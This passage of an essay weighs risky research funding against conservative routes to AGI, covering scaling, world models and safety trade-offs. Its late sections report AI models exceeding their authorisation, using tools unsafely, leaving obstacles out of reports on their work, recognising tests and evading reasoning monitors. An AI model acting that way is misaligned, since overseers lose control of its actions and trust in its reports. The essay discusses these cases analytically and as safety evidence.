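Studies of many projects avoid the worst of this problem because they include little-known researchers. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding biomedical research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, supports individual researchers for five years at a time. Its first review is fairly lenient, and it reduces funding gradually for researchers it doesn't renew. The standard NIH grant supports a specified project for three to five years, and renewal depends heavily on results.

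The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1994 and 2000, and a control group of 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on NIH grants. The economists weighted the control group so that it resembled the HHMI scientists before appointment, then compared how each group's output changed. HHMI appointment was associated with 39 percent more papers overall and 96 percent more papers in the top 1 percent by citations. The HHMI scientists also changed topics more.

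They also published 35 percent more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had written before appointment. But their total output rose by 39 percent, so the share of flops barely changed, while the share of great hits rose by about 40 percent. If that pattern is real, it is better than a mere increase in variance, because the hit rate rose without a matching rise in the failure rate.

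But HHMI picks people it expects to do brilliantly. Weighting can correct for differences in publications and prizes, but not for what a committee sees in an interview. HHMI also gives its scientists more money and considerable prestige, so the study can't isolate the effect of tolerating failure. I would treat 96 percent as an upper estimate of that effect.

### Does novelty pay?

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2015), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, asked whether taking risks benefits individual scientists. They used millions of abstracts from the medical database MEDLINE to build a network that links two chemicals if a paper studies them together. They classed a paper as innovative if it introduced a new chemical or a new link, and traditional if it returned to a known link. More than 60 percent of papers were traditional, and the mix had hardly changed in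 decades.

Innovative papers were more likely to become highly cited, but the study concluded that the extra citations didn't make up for the risk of ending up with nothing to publish. If innovative work earns R times the citations of traditional work when it gets published, its chance of publication must be at least 1/R times as high for the risk to be worthwhile. For example, if innovative work earns 30 percent more citations and traditional work has a 90 percent chance of publication, innovative work needs a chance of at least about 69 percent. Few people would expect a search for a truly new link to succeed that often. However, MEDLINE doesn't list failed projects, so the risk of not publishing has to be inferred.

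Foster and his colleagues found that prizewinners had innovated unusually often, which suggests that some scientists innovate for the chance of a very large reward rather than for the average one. This explanation is reasonable, but it relies on a sample of winners, which leaves out scientists who took the same risks and failed.

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, studied research papers from 2001. They called a paper novel if its reference list paired journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and they gave more weight to pairs from distant fields. About 11 percent of the papers were novel by this test. Citation counts varied more among the most novel papers than among ordinary ones, and over fifteen years the most novel papers were roughly 1.5 times as likely to be among the 1 percent most cited in their field. They had no such advantage in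 the first three years, and they tended to appear in less prestigious journals.

Because of that delay, a funder who counts citations after three years will see the drawbacks of novel research and miss most of its benefits. The funder might then end a viable line of research for the same reason that someone assessing the shotgun method in early 2001 would have rejected it.

None of this measures time saved, which premise 5 depends on. Celera's 2001 paper has thousands of citations, although the same genome was available from the public project that month. A paper can get many citations for being a few weeks early, while one that brings a discovery forward by ten years might get few because the field that would use it doesn't exist yet. Unusual pairs of journals are also a weak measure of risk, since some papers cite them only because of what the author happens to read.

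### Does peer review penalise risk?

If reviewers mark risky proposals down, fewer unproven designs get tried than the arrival model would justify. Boudreau and colleagues tested for this in 2016 by assigning 15 medical research proposals at random to 142 researchers, which gave 2,130 evaluations. Proposals that were more novel got lower scores. Because the assignment was random, harsher reviewers can't explain the difference. The low scores might still have been correct, since novel proposals may be worse on average.

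The best recent evidence comes from a much larger study. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examined the renewal of more than 100,000 NIH grants between 1980 and 2015. It used four measures of risk: whether a grant's papers had extremely high or low citation counts, whether they displaced earlier work, whether the scientist had moved away from her previous topics, and whether her topic was unusual for her field. By all four measures, NIH renewed risky grants markedly less often, after adjusting for the scientist, the grant and the institution. The penalty was larger for newcomers and in newer areas of research, where one would most want people to explore.

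The agreement between four imperfect measures is impressive, but it is harder to say that the reviewers were wrong. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill and colleagues, 2025) examined millions of papers and patents and found that work had less impact the further researchers moved from what they had done before. This also held when an outside shock, such as the pandemic, pushed them to move. Reviewers who are wary of a scientist changing fields may therefore be right, at least about the average. An average is a poor guide to work whose value lies in rare large successes, but renewal data can't show whether the rejected projects included enough of those, because projects without funding mostly don't happen.

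The study also includes only grants that NIH had already funded once, so its renewal figures don't capture any penalty that risky proposals face at first review. A design as unorthodox as Novamente might not have passed that review.

A funder could learn more by choosing proposals at random. Some funders, including the Swiss National Science Foundation, already draw lots between proposals that reviewers can't rank. If a funder did this for a set of risky proposals that reviewers had narrowly rejected, the funded and unfunded proposals would differ only by luck. The funder could then record when each result first appeared, regardless of who produced it, and measure how many years the funding saved. But for projects on the scale of a genome or a vaccine, the wait would be long and there would be very few proposals to compare.

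## Scaling language models against new designs

In 2007 Goertzel treated brain emulation as the safe route and an engineered design as the risky one. AI companies now choose mainly between two kinds of engineered design, scaled-up language models and new designs, and scaling has become the conservative choice. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the laboratory Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that companies love scaling because it is "a very low-risk way of investing your resources". By his account, a company that buys more computation and data knows it will get a better model, whereas one that pays for research can only tell its researchers to come up with something.

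Scaling is conservative in a different sense from emulation. Emulation looked safe because a faithful copy of a brain has to work, though nobody could say when anyone would make one. Scaling produces steady improvements, but nobody has shown that they will lead to AGI. It is also much faster than emulation. Emulation was decades away, so an unproven design could have arrived decades sooner. If scaling reaches AGI soon, a new design can save very little time.

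Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said research was now returning. The supply of training text is finite, and he doubted that models a hundred times larger would transform everything. He expected current methods to keep improving for a while and then "peter out". He also complained that everyone was now doing the same thing, leaving more companies than ideas. Models of herding between rivals would predict this, but the companies may all have chosen the best method available.

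### The recipe has already changed

GPT-3 learned almost everything by predicting text, a stage now called pre-training. Since 2024 developers have added a large second stage of reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 learned this way to write long chains of reasoning and to backtrack when they detected a mistake. Sutskever said, based on posts on Twitter, that companies were by then using more computation for this stage than for pre-training.

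Patel pointed out that pre-training had followed something close to a law of physics and asked what the equivalent was for the new recipe. Sutskever didn't offer one and said he wouldn't even call the new stage scaling. He added that it was becoming unclear whether a company was scaling or just finding better uses for its computers. His "low-risk" label therefore fits the old recipe better than the present one. Developers used all the text they could get for pre-training, but they have to choose the problems for reinforcement learning, and Sutskever suspected that they take inspiration from the tests that will be used to judge their models.

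He compared the result to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins, but has a less impressive career than a friend who did well after 100 hours. If the comparison is right, test scores overstate what the models can do on other tasks.

*AI #196*, Zvi's weekly newsletter from late November 2026, reports that OpenAI has since released figures showing how its models' pre-training perplexity had improved over time. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. If other companies released the same figures, outsiders could see whether pre-training, the older and more predictable method, was still producing gains or whether reinforcement learning now accounted for most of the progress.

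### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun, who considers language models a dead end, left Meta in late 2025 to build something else after about twelve years as its chief AI scientist. His company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) covers a July talk in which LeCun explained his view of language models.

AMI Labs wants a world model, which is a system that learns from observation how the world works and predicts what an action will lead to. LeCun's design for one is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Most video models try to predict every pixel of the next frame. On a tree-lined road, that means spending a lot of effort on leaves, whose exact movements are unpredictable and don't matter to the driver. A JEPA first turns each frame into a shorter list of numbers and predicts only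 that list. If f is the part that summarises a frame, g the part that predicts, x the present frame, a the action and y the next frame, training reduces the error

‖g(f(x), a) − f(y)‖².

If f turns every frame into the same list, the error is zero even though the model has learned nothing. Designers prevent this by penalising summaries that don't vary enough, or by computing the target with a slowly changing copy of f.

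The best-known result came from Meta before LeCun left. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then on about 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. To plan a movement, the robot tried out possible actions inside the model and picked those predicted to bring it closest to a picture of the goal. It could pick up and place unfamiliar objects in rooms it had never seen, succeeding in 65 to 80 percent of attempts. The small amount of robot data supports LeCun's case, although the model had already trained on the million hours of video. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* points out that this kind of planning has so far been limited to fairly short, specific tasks.

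In November 2026 LeCun and two co-authors released a preprint about questions of the form "what if I had done something else?" Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026) explains it with a boat that an unknown current pushes off course. Suppose the model predicts that a boat heading north will end up 10 km north, but the real boat ends up 10 km north and 3 km east. The current must have carried it 3 km east, so if it had headed west instead, it would have ended up about 7 km west. The preprint's method makes this kind of correction without retraining the model. In four physics simulators, it raised the share of variation in outcomes that the model could explain from 38–46 percent to 86–96 percent.

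That is a large gain, but it was in simulators, and the paper hasn't been peer reviewed. It also includes a proof, which applies to LeCun's own programme, that a world model trained only on what actually happened can't answer such questions by itself, however much data it gets. More scale doesn't remove every gap in a world model either. Tech Times summed up earlier preprints from LeCun's circle, published in late May, as supporting the aim of JEPA while showing that current models remain brittle.

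Other organizations are pursuing the same idea as AMI Labs. Google DeepMind announced plans for large world models at the start of 2025. A university institute in Abu Dhabi released PAN 2, which WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) describes as predicting changes in an internal representation and then turning them back into video. A JEPA skips that last step. Rebuilding the video takes computation, but it lets people compare a prediction with what really happened.

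### Learning from less

Two other laboratories think the main problem is that current methods need too much data. Flapping Airplanes, whose founder Ben Spector took leave from a PhD at Stanford, raised $180 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to Mint. It had 11 employees, one of them still in high school. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that Flapping Airplanes estimates people need between 100,000 and a million times less data to learn than current models do. The company is considering new ways to measure error during training, and possibly a replacement for gradient descent, which trains nearly all neural networks by making small corrections to their weights. Later in the year it raised another $1 billion, still without a product, according to Ámbito's *Neolabs*.

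Core Automation has a more modest target. Its founder, Jerry Tworek, says he left OpenAI because this kind of basic research was no longer a priority there. He wants models that need 100 times less data and keep learning from experience, and in early 2026 he was seeking $500 million to $1 billion. By Flapping Airplanes' estimate, these models would still need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a person. The improvement would be valuable anyway, because in the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, it would have the same effect as training on 100 times as much text. With their exponent of about 0.28, that would remove nearly three quarters of the error caused by limited data.

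Neither company has published a result showing that its method works at a useful size. Their estimates of human efficiency are good reason to believe a better method exists, because people evidently have one, but they don't help predict whether 11 people will find it.

### Learning from experience

Another group wants machines to learn mostly by trial and error, with little or no human text. The precedent is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go in 2017 by playing against itself and beat the version that had learned from human games. David Silver led that work. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and Sutton argued that human data will limit AI and that systems should learn from long streams of their own actions. Silver has since left DeepMind to start a company based on this approach.

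Go is an easy case for reinforcement learning because the rules are fixed, a game can run in a fraction of a second and the winner is clear. A person learning to run a business gets slow, ambiguous results, one at a time. Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly with such feedback because the model may take thousands of steps before it gets a grade, and that grade then applies to every step, good or bad.

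Sutskever expected part of the answer to be a value function, which estimates during a task how well it is going. Sutton and Andrew Barto worked out a way to train one in the 1980s, called temporal-difference learning. In its simplest form, the program changes its estimate V of the present situation s by

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + V(s′) − V(s)],

where r is any reward just received, s′ is the next situation and α sets the size of the correction. A chess program that rated its chances at 60 percent before losing a piece and 40 percent afterwards learns from the blunder straight away, without waiting for the end of the game. Sutskever thought that anything a value function makes possible is also possible without one, only more slowly. So it would make the present recipe cheaper, and he didn't offer it as the missing idea.

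Sutskever wouldn't say what the missing idea was, because companies no longer discuss such things freely. He said only that it concerns generalisation, meaning how well a system handles cases unlike those it was trained on. People learn mathematics and programming from few examples, and evolution can't have prepared them for either. He took this as proof that a better principle of learning exists. Goertzel reasons the same way in his first premise. Sutskever acknowledged one obstacle, that neurons may do more computation than people think.

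SSI has raised billions of dollars on this basis. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* puts the total at $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia, while Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts it at $7 billion. In late August, Globes quoted an investor who expected SSI's first model within days. It also reported speculation that the model's weights change as it reads, so that it keeps what it learns after a conversation ends. SSI does not appear to have released the model since.

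### How well the conservative route is doing

Supporters of scaling can point to how quickly language models have been passing tests designed to stay hard for years. One such test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best language model scored 0.50 percent around the test's release in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It scored 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's working memory.

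ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to what the critics say is missing, because a player must learn each game from a short experience of it. The result is therefore hard for them to dismiss, though they can reply that the model's weights stay fixed while it plays, so it forgets the game afterwards, and that six months is long enough for a company to train on similar games.

FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems. When Epoch AI, a research group, launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. About 14 months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent. Between the two results, Epoch found errors in 42 percent of the problems across FrontierMath and replaced the original 50 in this tier with a corrected set of 43. The scores therefore aren't exactly comparable, but the corrections couldn't plausibly explain such a large rise.

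News since September supports the same conclusion. Zvi reports that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so mathematicians mainly still need to confirm that it states the right theorem. If the proof holds, a language model has helped solve a problem that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 160 years.

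Less of this progress has reached ordinary work. In 2025, Sutskever described a model that fixes a bug by introducing a second one, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. Models have remained uneven since. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and Zvi, in *AI #197*, judged it more intelligent but worse than before in many practical respects.

All of these systems combine pre-training with reinforcement learning, and they use a lot of computation for each answer. Their success is good evidence for the approach of companies that scale language models, but weaker evidence that GPT-3's recipe would have been enough with more computers.

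### Why it might stall

A shortage of text is one reason scaling language models might stall. In *How to Train Your Robot*, Potter (2026) cites an Epoch finding that training sets for language models have doubled about every six months, and says the largest now hold tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Epoch estimated in 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion usable tokens of public text. A developer who already uses 30 trillion and keeps doubling would need all of it in about 20 months.

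Reinforcement learning gets around this by having the model produce its own training data. But as Patel explains in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the model must have some chance of reaching a correct solution before training can reinforce it. If it succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts, a thousand attempts give it a 63 percent chance of at least one success to learn from. If it succeeds once in a million, the same thousand attempts give it a 0.1 percent chance. Companies therefore pay experts in many fields to write examples and grading rules, even for tasks like polishing a Word document. Patel suspects that models have improved mostly because of this widening supply of data, with little progress in how efficiently they learn from it.

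He estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens has had about 100,000 times as much. The comparison is a bit unfair, since people also learn from what they see and touch, and a company can train a model once and copy it as often as it likes. Inefficient learning may be acceptable for common jobs. It is a bigger problem when the data don't exist, such as when a model has to learn how one particular office works.

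Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI and computation, emphasizes how much computation scaling requires. Under Kaplan's scaling law, halving a model's loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much computation. Ord also argues that reinforcement learning improved quickly because companies started with so little of it. When it used 1 percent of a model's training computation, they could multiply it by ten and raise the total by only 9 percent. When it uses half, the same tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". His arithmetic is sound, but small reductions in loss have brought large gains in ability before, and better methods can reduce the computation needed.

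LeCun's objection is more basic. Before leaving Meta he said, as quoted in Transformer, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." One of his older arguments is that a model that writes one word at a time will drift away from the right answer. If each word has a one in a thousand chance of ruining the answer, a thousand-word answer comes out right only 37 percent of the time. This assumes the model can't recover from a mistake. Models trained to check their reasoning often do, and they couldn't produce a 76,000-line proof otherwise. In mathematics, though, a program like Lean flags their mistakes, and LeCun's argument is stronger in areas that have no such check.

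Many researchers have shared his view. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76 percent of 475 respondents, mostly academics, thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They answered before nearly all of the results above, so a new survey might come out differently. The question was also vague. Someone who thought GPT-3's approach needed something new could count reinforcement learning as that addition, while an optimist could count it as a current approach.

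For funders, it matters more whether the large companies can add the missing pieces to their existing models. They added reinforcement learning without starting over. They might be able to add a world model the same way, but a replacement for gradient descent might require them to start over.

### The rule with present dates

Under the m/D rule derived earlier, a lone team should try an unproven design only if the design's chance of being viable exceeds the time it would need divided by the time the conservative route would take. Suppose scaling language models would produce AGI in five years. Trying a design that also needs five years can't save time, and would break even only if the design were certain to work. A design that needs two years must be more than 40 percent likely to be viable to be worth trying.

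| Scaling arrives in | Design needs 2 years | Design needs 5 years | Design needs 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 40% | No gain | No gain |
| 10 years | 20% | 50% | No gain |
| 20 years | 10% | 25% | 50% |

With Goertzel's dates, the threshold was 39 percent for a design that needed 13 years. Today a design would have to be ready in about two years to face the same threshold, and few of the new laboratories promise one that soon. If scaling would reach AGI even sooner, the threshold is higher. Zvi wrote in *AI #195* in November 2026 that, if trends continued, superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year.

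A good early test would help the challengers. Suppose that six months of small experiments could show reliably whether the two-year design was viable. Scaling still takes five years from the day the team turns to it. The expected total is then

0.5 + 2q + 5(1 − q) = 5.5 − 3q

years, where q is the chance that the design is viable. That is less than five whenever q is above 17 percent. Sutskever thinks cheap tests are possible. Two graphics processors were enough for the 2012 image-recognition network, and no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64. Patel replied that people adopted the transformer only after it had proved itself at larger and larger sizes, and asked how SSI would tell the next transformer from 49 other ideas that look good when small. Sutskever answered that SSI had enough computation for research, since its rivals spend much of theirs on serving customers.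 SSI has nevertheless gone on to get much more, including Nvidia's latest hardware, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

### Why people still bet on new designs

Sutskever doesn't share the assumption that scaling will reach AGI in five years. He estimated that a machine that learns as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away, which is too slow to beat a route that takes five. He can still be right to try, because he expects current methods to stall before they reach that point. He and someone who believes in scaling could agree on SSI's chances and still disagree about whether anyone should work there.

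Doubt about scaling lowers the threshold for a new design. If a team gives scaling a 50 percent chance of being viable, and treats its five years as an average wait instead of a fixed date, the 40 percent requirement for a two-year design falls to 20 percent. An independent design with a 20 percent chance would also raise the chance that somebody eventually succeeds from 50 to 60 percent. The routes aren't fully independent, since nearly all of them train neural networks on the same kinds of chip. But a design that addresses the most likely cause of scaling's failure is a better backup than its overall chance of success suggests. If scaling stalls for lack of data, for example, researchers will want a method that needs less of it.

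The rule also assumes a single team, which is a poor description of the present. Companies will keep scaling whatever LeCun or Spector does, so a new laboratory doesn't delay them much, except by hiring some of their researchers. If scaling arrives in five years, a parallel design with a 20 percent chance of being viable brings the expected first arrival forward by about four months if it needs five years, and by nearly eight months if it needs two. With the same odds, a second project alongside Goertzel's emulation brought it forward by 4.2 years. It is doubtful that a few months justify billions of dollars, so on speed alone the new laboratories are mostly a hedge against scaling stalling.

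A laboratory that succeeds with a new design might still not reach AGI first. Sutskever expected that once one company had a machine that learns like a person, its rivals would at least know that something different was possible and would start looking for it. A large company could then combine the idea with its own models and computers and reach AGI before the laboratory whose work had saved everyone time.

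Investors don't need to back the first team to reach AGI, or even care when it arrives. Mint reports that they are looking for the next OpenAI. Suppose that success would make Flapping Airplanes worth $300 billion. An investor who bought in at its January valuation of $1.5 billion would break even on average if the chance of success were 0.5 percent, ignoring delay and later share issues. If those share issues halved the investor's stake, the required chance would be 1 percent. Both are far below 40 percent, so a well-informed investor can back a design that a team in a hurry should avoid.

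Ámbito points out that a cheaper way to train models would be worth a lot to companies already operating at large scale, whether or not it led to AGI. Ashu Garg, an investor at Foundation Capital, disagrees that a partial success would be valuable. He told Mint that the vast majority of these laboratories will end up only incrementally better than the alternatives, and that such companies "don't matter".

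The money these laboratories have raised is a poor guide to their chances of finding a viable design. Even the total is uncertain. The Economist, as Singh reports, counted 29 such laboratories with $23 billion between them, while the venture firm Leonis Capital counted 119 with $94.3 billion, according to Sina Tech's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). Leonis compares them to biotechnology companies, which also need years of funding before anyone knows whether the science works. But a drug company has to pass a series of clinical trials, and investors can revalue it after each one. An AI laboratory has no such schedule, and Leonis found that its valuation often depends on who has agreed to join and how eagerly investors competed in the last round.

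## When the faster route is also the more dangerous one

An investor in one of the new laboratories risks losing money if its design fails, but a design that works may harm other people. The design more likely to fail can therefore be the one less likely to cause harm. Suppose one design has a 20 percent chance of working and, if it works, a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, which makes its overall chance of causing one 10 percent. A second design is certain to work and has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The second design is twice as likely to cause a catastrophe, even though most people would call it the safe choice.

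That comparison treats each design as the only attempt. If the certain design is coming anyway and the doubtful one would get there first if it worked, the overall chance of catastrophe is

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 20% = 26%.

Adding the doubtful design raises the danger from 20 to 26 percent. So a funder who follows the arrival model and adds a second route to save years also needs to know whether that route would produce a safer or more dangerous machine than the first route would.

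### Ranking the routes

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, explains why Bostrom ranks brain-inspired AI as less safe than both engineered designs and whole brain emulation. A brain-inspired AI copies enough of the brain's messy design to make it harder to give chosen values than a program written from scratch, but not enough to inherit compassion, as a copy of a decent person would. Eth describes safety plotted against similarity to the brain as a J-shaped curve, with brain-inspired AI at the bottom.

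In The Conversation, Bostrom compares brain-inspired AI to copying a classmate's exam answers. He prefers a mathematical route because it would force programmers to understand what they were doing. He also objects to brute computing force, because enough hardware can partly replace insight. By that standard, scaled language models look like a route to avoid, even though companies favour scaling as a low-risk investment.

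A design can be well understood and still be dangerous. Bostrom's example is AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that would be superintelligent if it had a physically impossible amount of computing power. Its definition is completely explicit, and as far as he can tell it would destroy the world.

Whole brain emulation looks safer, but Bostrom expects work on it to produce brain-inspired AI first. According to Eth, Bostrom also argues that building emulations first adds another dangerous transition, because engineered AI will eventually be more powerful than any emulation and people will have to survive its arrival anyway.

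Eth replies that emulations could make the later transition safer. Brains tolerate small errors, and psychiatrists know something about screening human minds. A single emulation would be one more human-level mind among billions, none of which has taken over the world. Emulations might also think a thousand times faster than the people they came from, which would give them more time to work on safety. But Eth concedes that if employers decide whom to copy, they may select for profit rather than ethics. Bostrom expects early emulations to be distorted, "human-ish" minds, which would be a further problem because Eth's safeguards depend on a good copy.

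The disagreement depends on how likely an emulation programme is to produce brain-inspired AI instead of emulations, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that engineered AI carries a 30 percent risk of catastrophe if ordinary people build it, and that the arrival of emulations carries a 5 percent risk. Emulation first is safer if the emulations can get the later risk from engineered AI below about 26 percent, which is a small reduction. If they halve it to 15 percent, the total risk is about 19 percent. But suppose the programme may produce brain-inspired AI instead, with a 50 percent risk. If the chance of that exceeds about 35 percent, the programme is more dangerous than going straight to engineered AI. Bostrom could therefore be right to avoid emulation research even if Eth is right about emulations.

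Eth proposes being selective about which brain technologies to speed up. Emulation depends more on detailed data than brain-inspired AI does, so he favors tools that supply such data, specifically nanoscale neural probes. These hypothetical devices would record from inside a living brain at a finer scale than single cells. He thinks emulation is unlikely without them because its builders need to see how synapses behave in living tissue.

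But the same probes would also help people work out what a brain circuit does, as Eth acknowledges in his account of brain-inspired AI. If probes brought emulation forward by ten years and brain-inspired AI by fifteen, brain-inspired AI, the less safe route, could arrive first. His rule of judging a technology by which route it speeds up most is sound, but applying it requires forecasts that nobody can make with much confidence.

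### Does the theory have to come first?

Bostrom wanted builders to be able to prove theorems about their system's behavior. Goertzel did not think they had to wait for such proofs, and he defended his view in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). Luke Muehlhauser was then executive director of the Singularity Institute, where Goertzel had been director of research five years earlier.

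Goertzel complained that people at the institute kept telling him an AGI built without a rigorous theory of friendliness would almost certainly destroy humanity. He called this the "Scary Idea". When he asked for an argument, they said that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people. He replied that nobody planned to pick one at random. He proposed to build a roughly human-like mind with benign goals, then raise it with care and bring it into society. At that point, he said, they claimed only that the risk was above zero.

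Muehlhauser conceded that the view was common at the institute and that nobody had published an argument for it that he found clear and formal enough. He promised to attempt one and write up whatever held up. Goertzel was also relying on intuition. He suspected that a very intelligent machine would drift away from a stupid goal, such as reshaping every molecule into Mickey Mouse, but admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this. Muehlhauser thought such a machine would probably keep its goal, because an agent that wants more Mickey Mouses has a reason to avoid changes that would make it stop wanting them.

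Goertzel had the stronger argument about the words "almost certainly", but his own standard was too lenient. He said he would stop if given a rational argument that his work would "most probably" be destructive. A builder who followed that rule could continue a project with a 30 percent chance of killing everyone.

Muehlhauser preferred to work from theory, and would have built an AI on computable approximations to Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every computable explanation of the data and favours the simple ones. He accepted that the ideal can't be computed, and Goertzel doubted that anyone could build a powerful system on it with realistic hardware. Builders who insist on theory may therefore have to wait for a theory of machines they can make, while others go ahead without one.

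### The debt a working system leaves

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, uses the term "intellectual debt" for what people build up when they rely on things that work without knowing why. Aspirin is a standard example. Bayer began selling it in 1899, and John Vane explained its main mechanism in 1971. His explanation didn't reveal the risk of Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness that researchers linked to aspirin in feverish children around 1980. Warnings to parents then nearly eliminated the illness, although researchers still don't fully understand aspirin's part in it. Because people didn't understand the drug, the harm went unnoticed for years, but they could still stop it once they saw the pattern.

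OpenAI had a problem of this kind in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In some tests, it also failed to accurately disclose what it had done.

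The model's faults were connected with its strengths. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become more capable at complex tasks and less inclined to stop before finishing them, but it could also continue without asking permission or use outside tools when that was unsafe. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making a model more persistent and preventing unauthorised actions. A weaker model might have given up on a task before reaching a limit it shouldn't cross.

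OpenAI found the problem before release, which supports testing, but it still had to investigate the cause. Tests alone give weak assurance about rare failures. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a violation, its developers can be about 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below one in a thousand. At a million tasks a day, that could still mean up to a thousand violations daily.

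That calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's safety report on the later GPT-6.2 Astra. The report found that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the version before the shelved one, on most tests of alignment (whether a system does what people intend). But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

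Zvi thinks the similar scores suggest that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. His expectation is a forecast, and the scores could also mean that OpenAI fixed the fault. They don't show whether OpenAI understood the fault or only trained away the visible behaviour.

### What aircraft and software suggest

The usual reply is that engineers make complicated machines safe by using them, finding the faults and fixing them. Air travel is the strongest example. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that airline passengers' risk of death fell from one per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, about a 40-fold improvement.

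Airlines learned much of what they know from accidents. The Comet was the first jet airliner in service, and two of them broke up in the air in early 1954. Investigators put a Comet fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside to imitate flights, until the metal split from fatigue. The manufacturer's own fatigue test had missed this weakness because an earlier high-pressure test on the same section had happened to make the metal last longer. Software companies can rely even more on learning from failures, because they can send a correction to millions of computers overnight.

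Theory helped the Comet investigators, who knew what to look for because engineers had been studying metal fatigue for about a century. They also had wreckage to examine. When a model's account of its work is false, developers lose some of the equivalent evidence, although they can keep separate logs of what the model does.

Repair after deployment also requires that people survive the failure and can correct it before it spreads. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults met those conditions, at least as far as OpenAI's tests went. But copies of a model share the same flaw and can all act on it at once, whereas the Comets failed one at a time. And if a failure were irreversible, nobody could use it to improve the next version. The aircraft record is therefore good evidence for fixing recoverable faults after deployment, but Goertzel can't learn from it how to handle a fault he gets only one chance to avoid.

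### A quick fix and a long redesign

Safety researchers face much the same choice as the people who build AGI. They can improve existing systems a little at a time or try a new design that may never work. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose working on both in parallel.

Their design, Scientist AI, would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. One part, a world model, proposes theories that could account for the data. The other, an inference machine, estimates the probability of an answer by averaging over those theories:

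P(answer | question) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory).

Suppose an AI agent asks to change a hospital's software. One theory of how the software works has a 70 percent chance of being right and implies a 1 percent risk of harm. A rival theory has a 30 percent chance and implies a 40 percent risk. Weighted by those chances, the average risk is 12.7 percent. If the hospital's limit is 5 percent, a Scientist AI acting as a guardrail would block the change, while a system that used only the more likely theory would allow it.

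The quick version further trains an existing leading model to produce explanatory hypotheses, so that it can serve as this kind of guardrail. The long version trains a new system from scratch. Bengio and colleagues expect much stronger assurances from the long version, because it would avoid the risks they associate with imitating people and with reinforcement learning. Nobody knows when dangerous systems will arrive, so they want the best available protection ready at any point, an approach they call "anytime preparedness".

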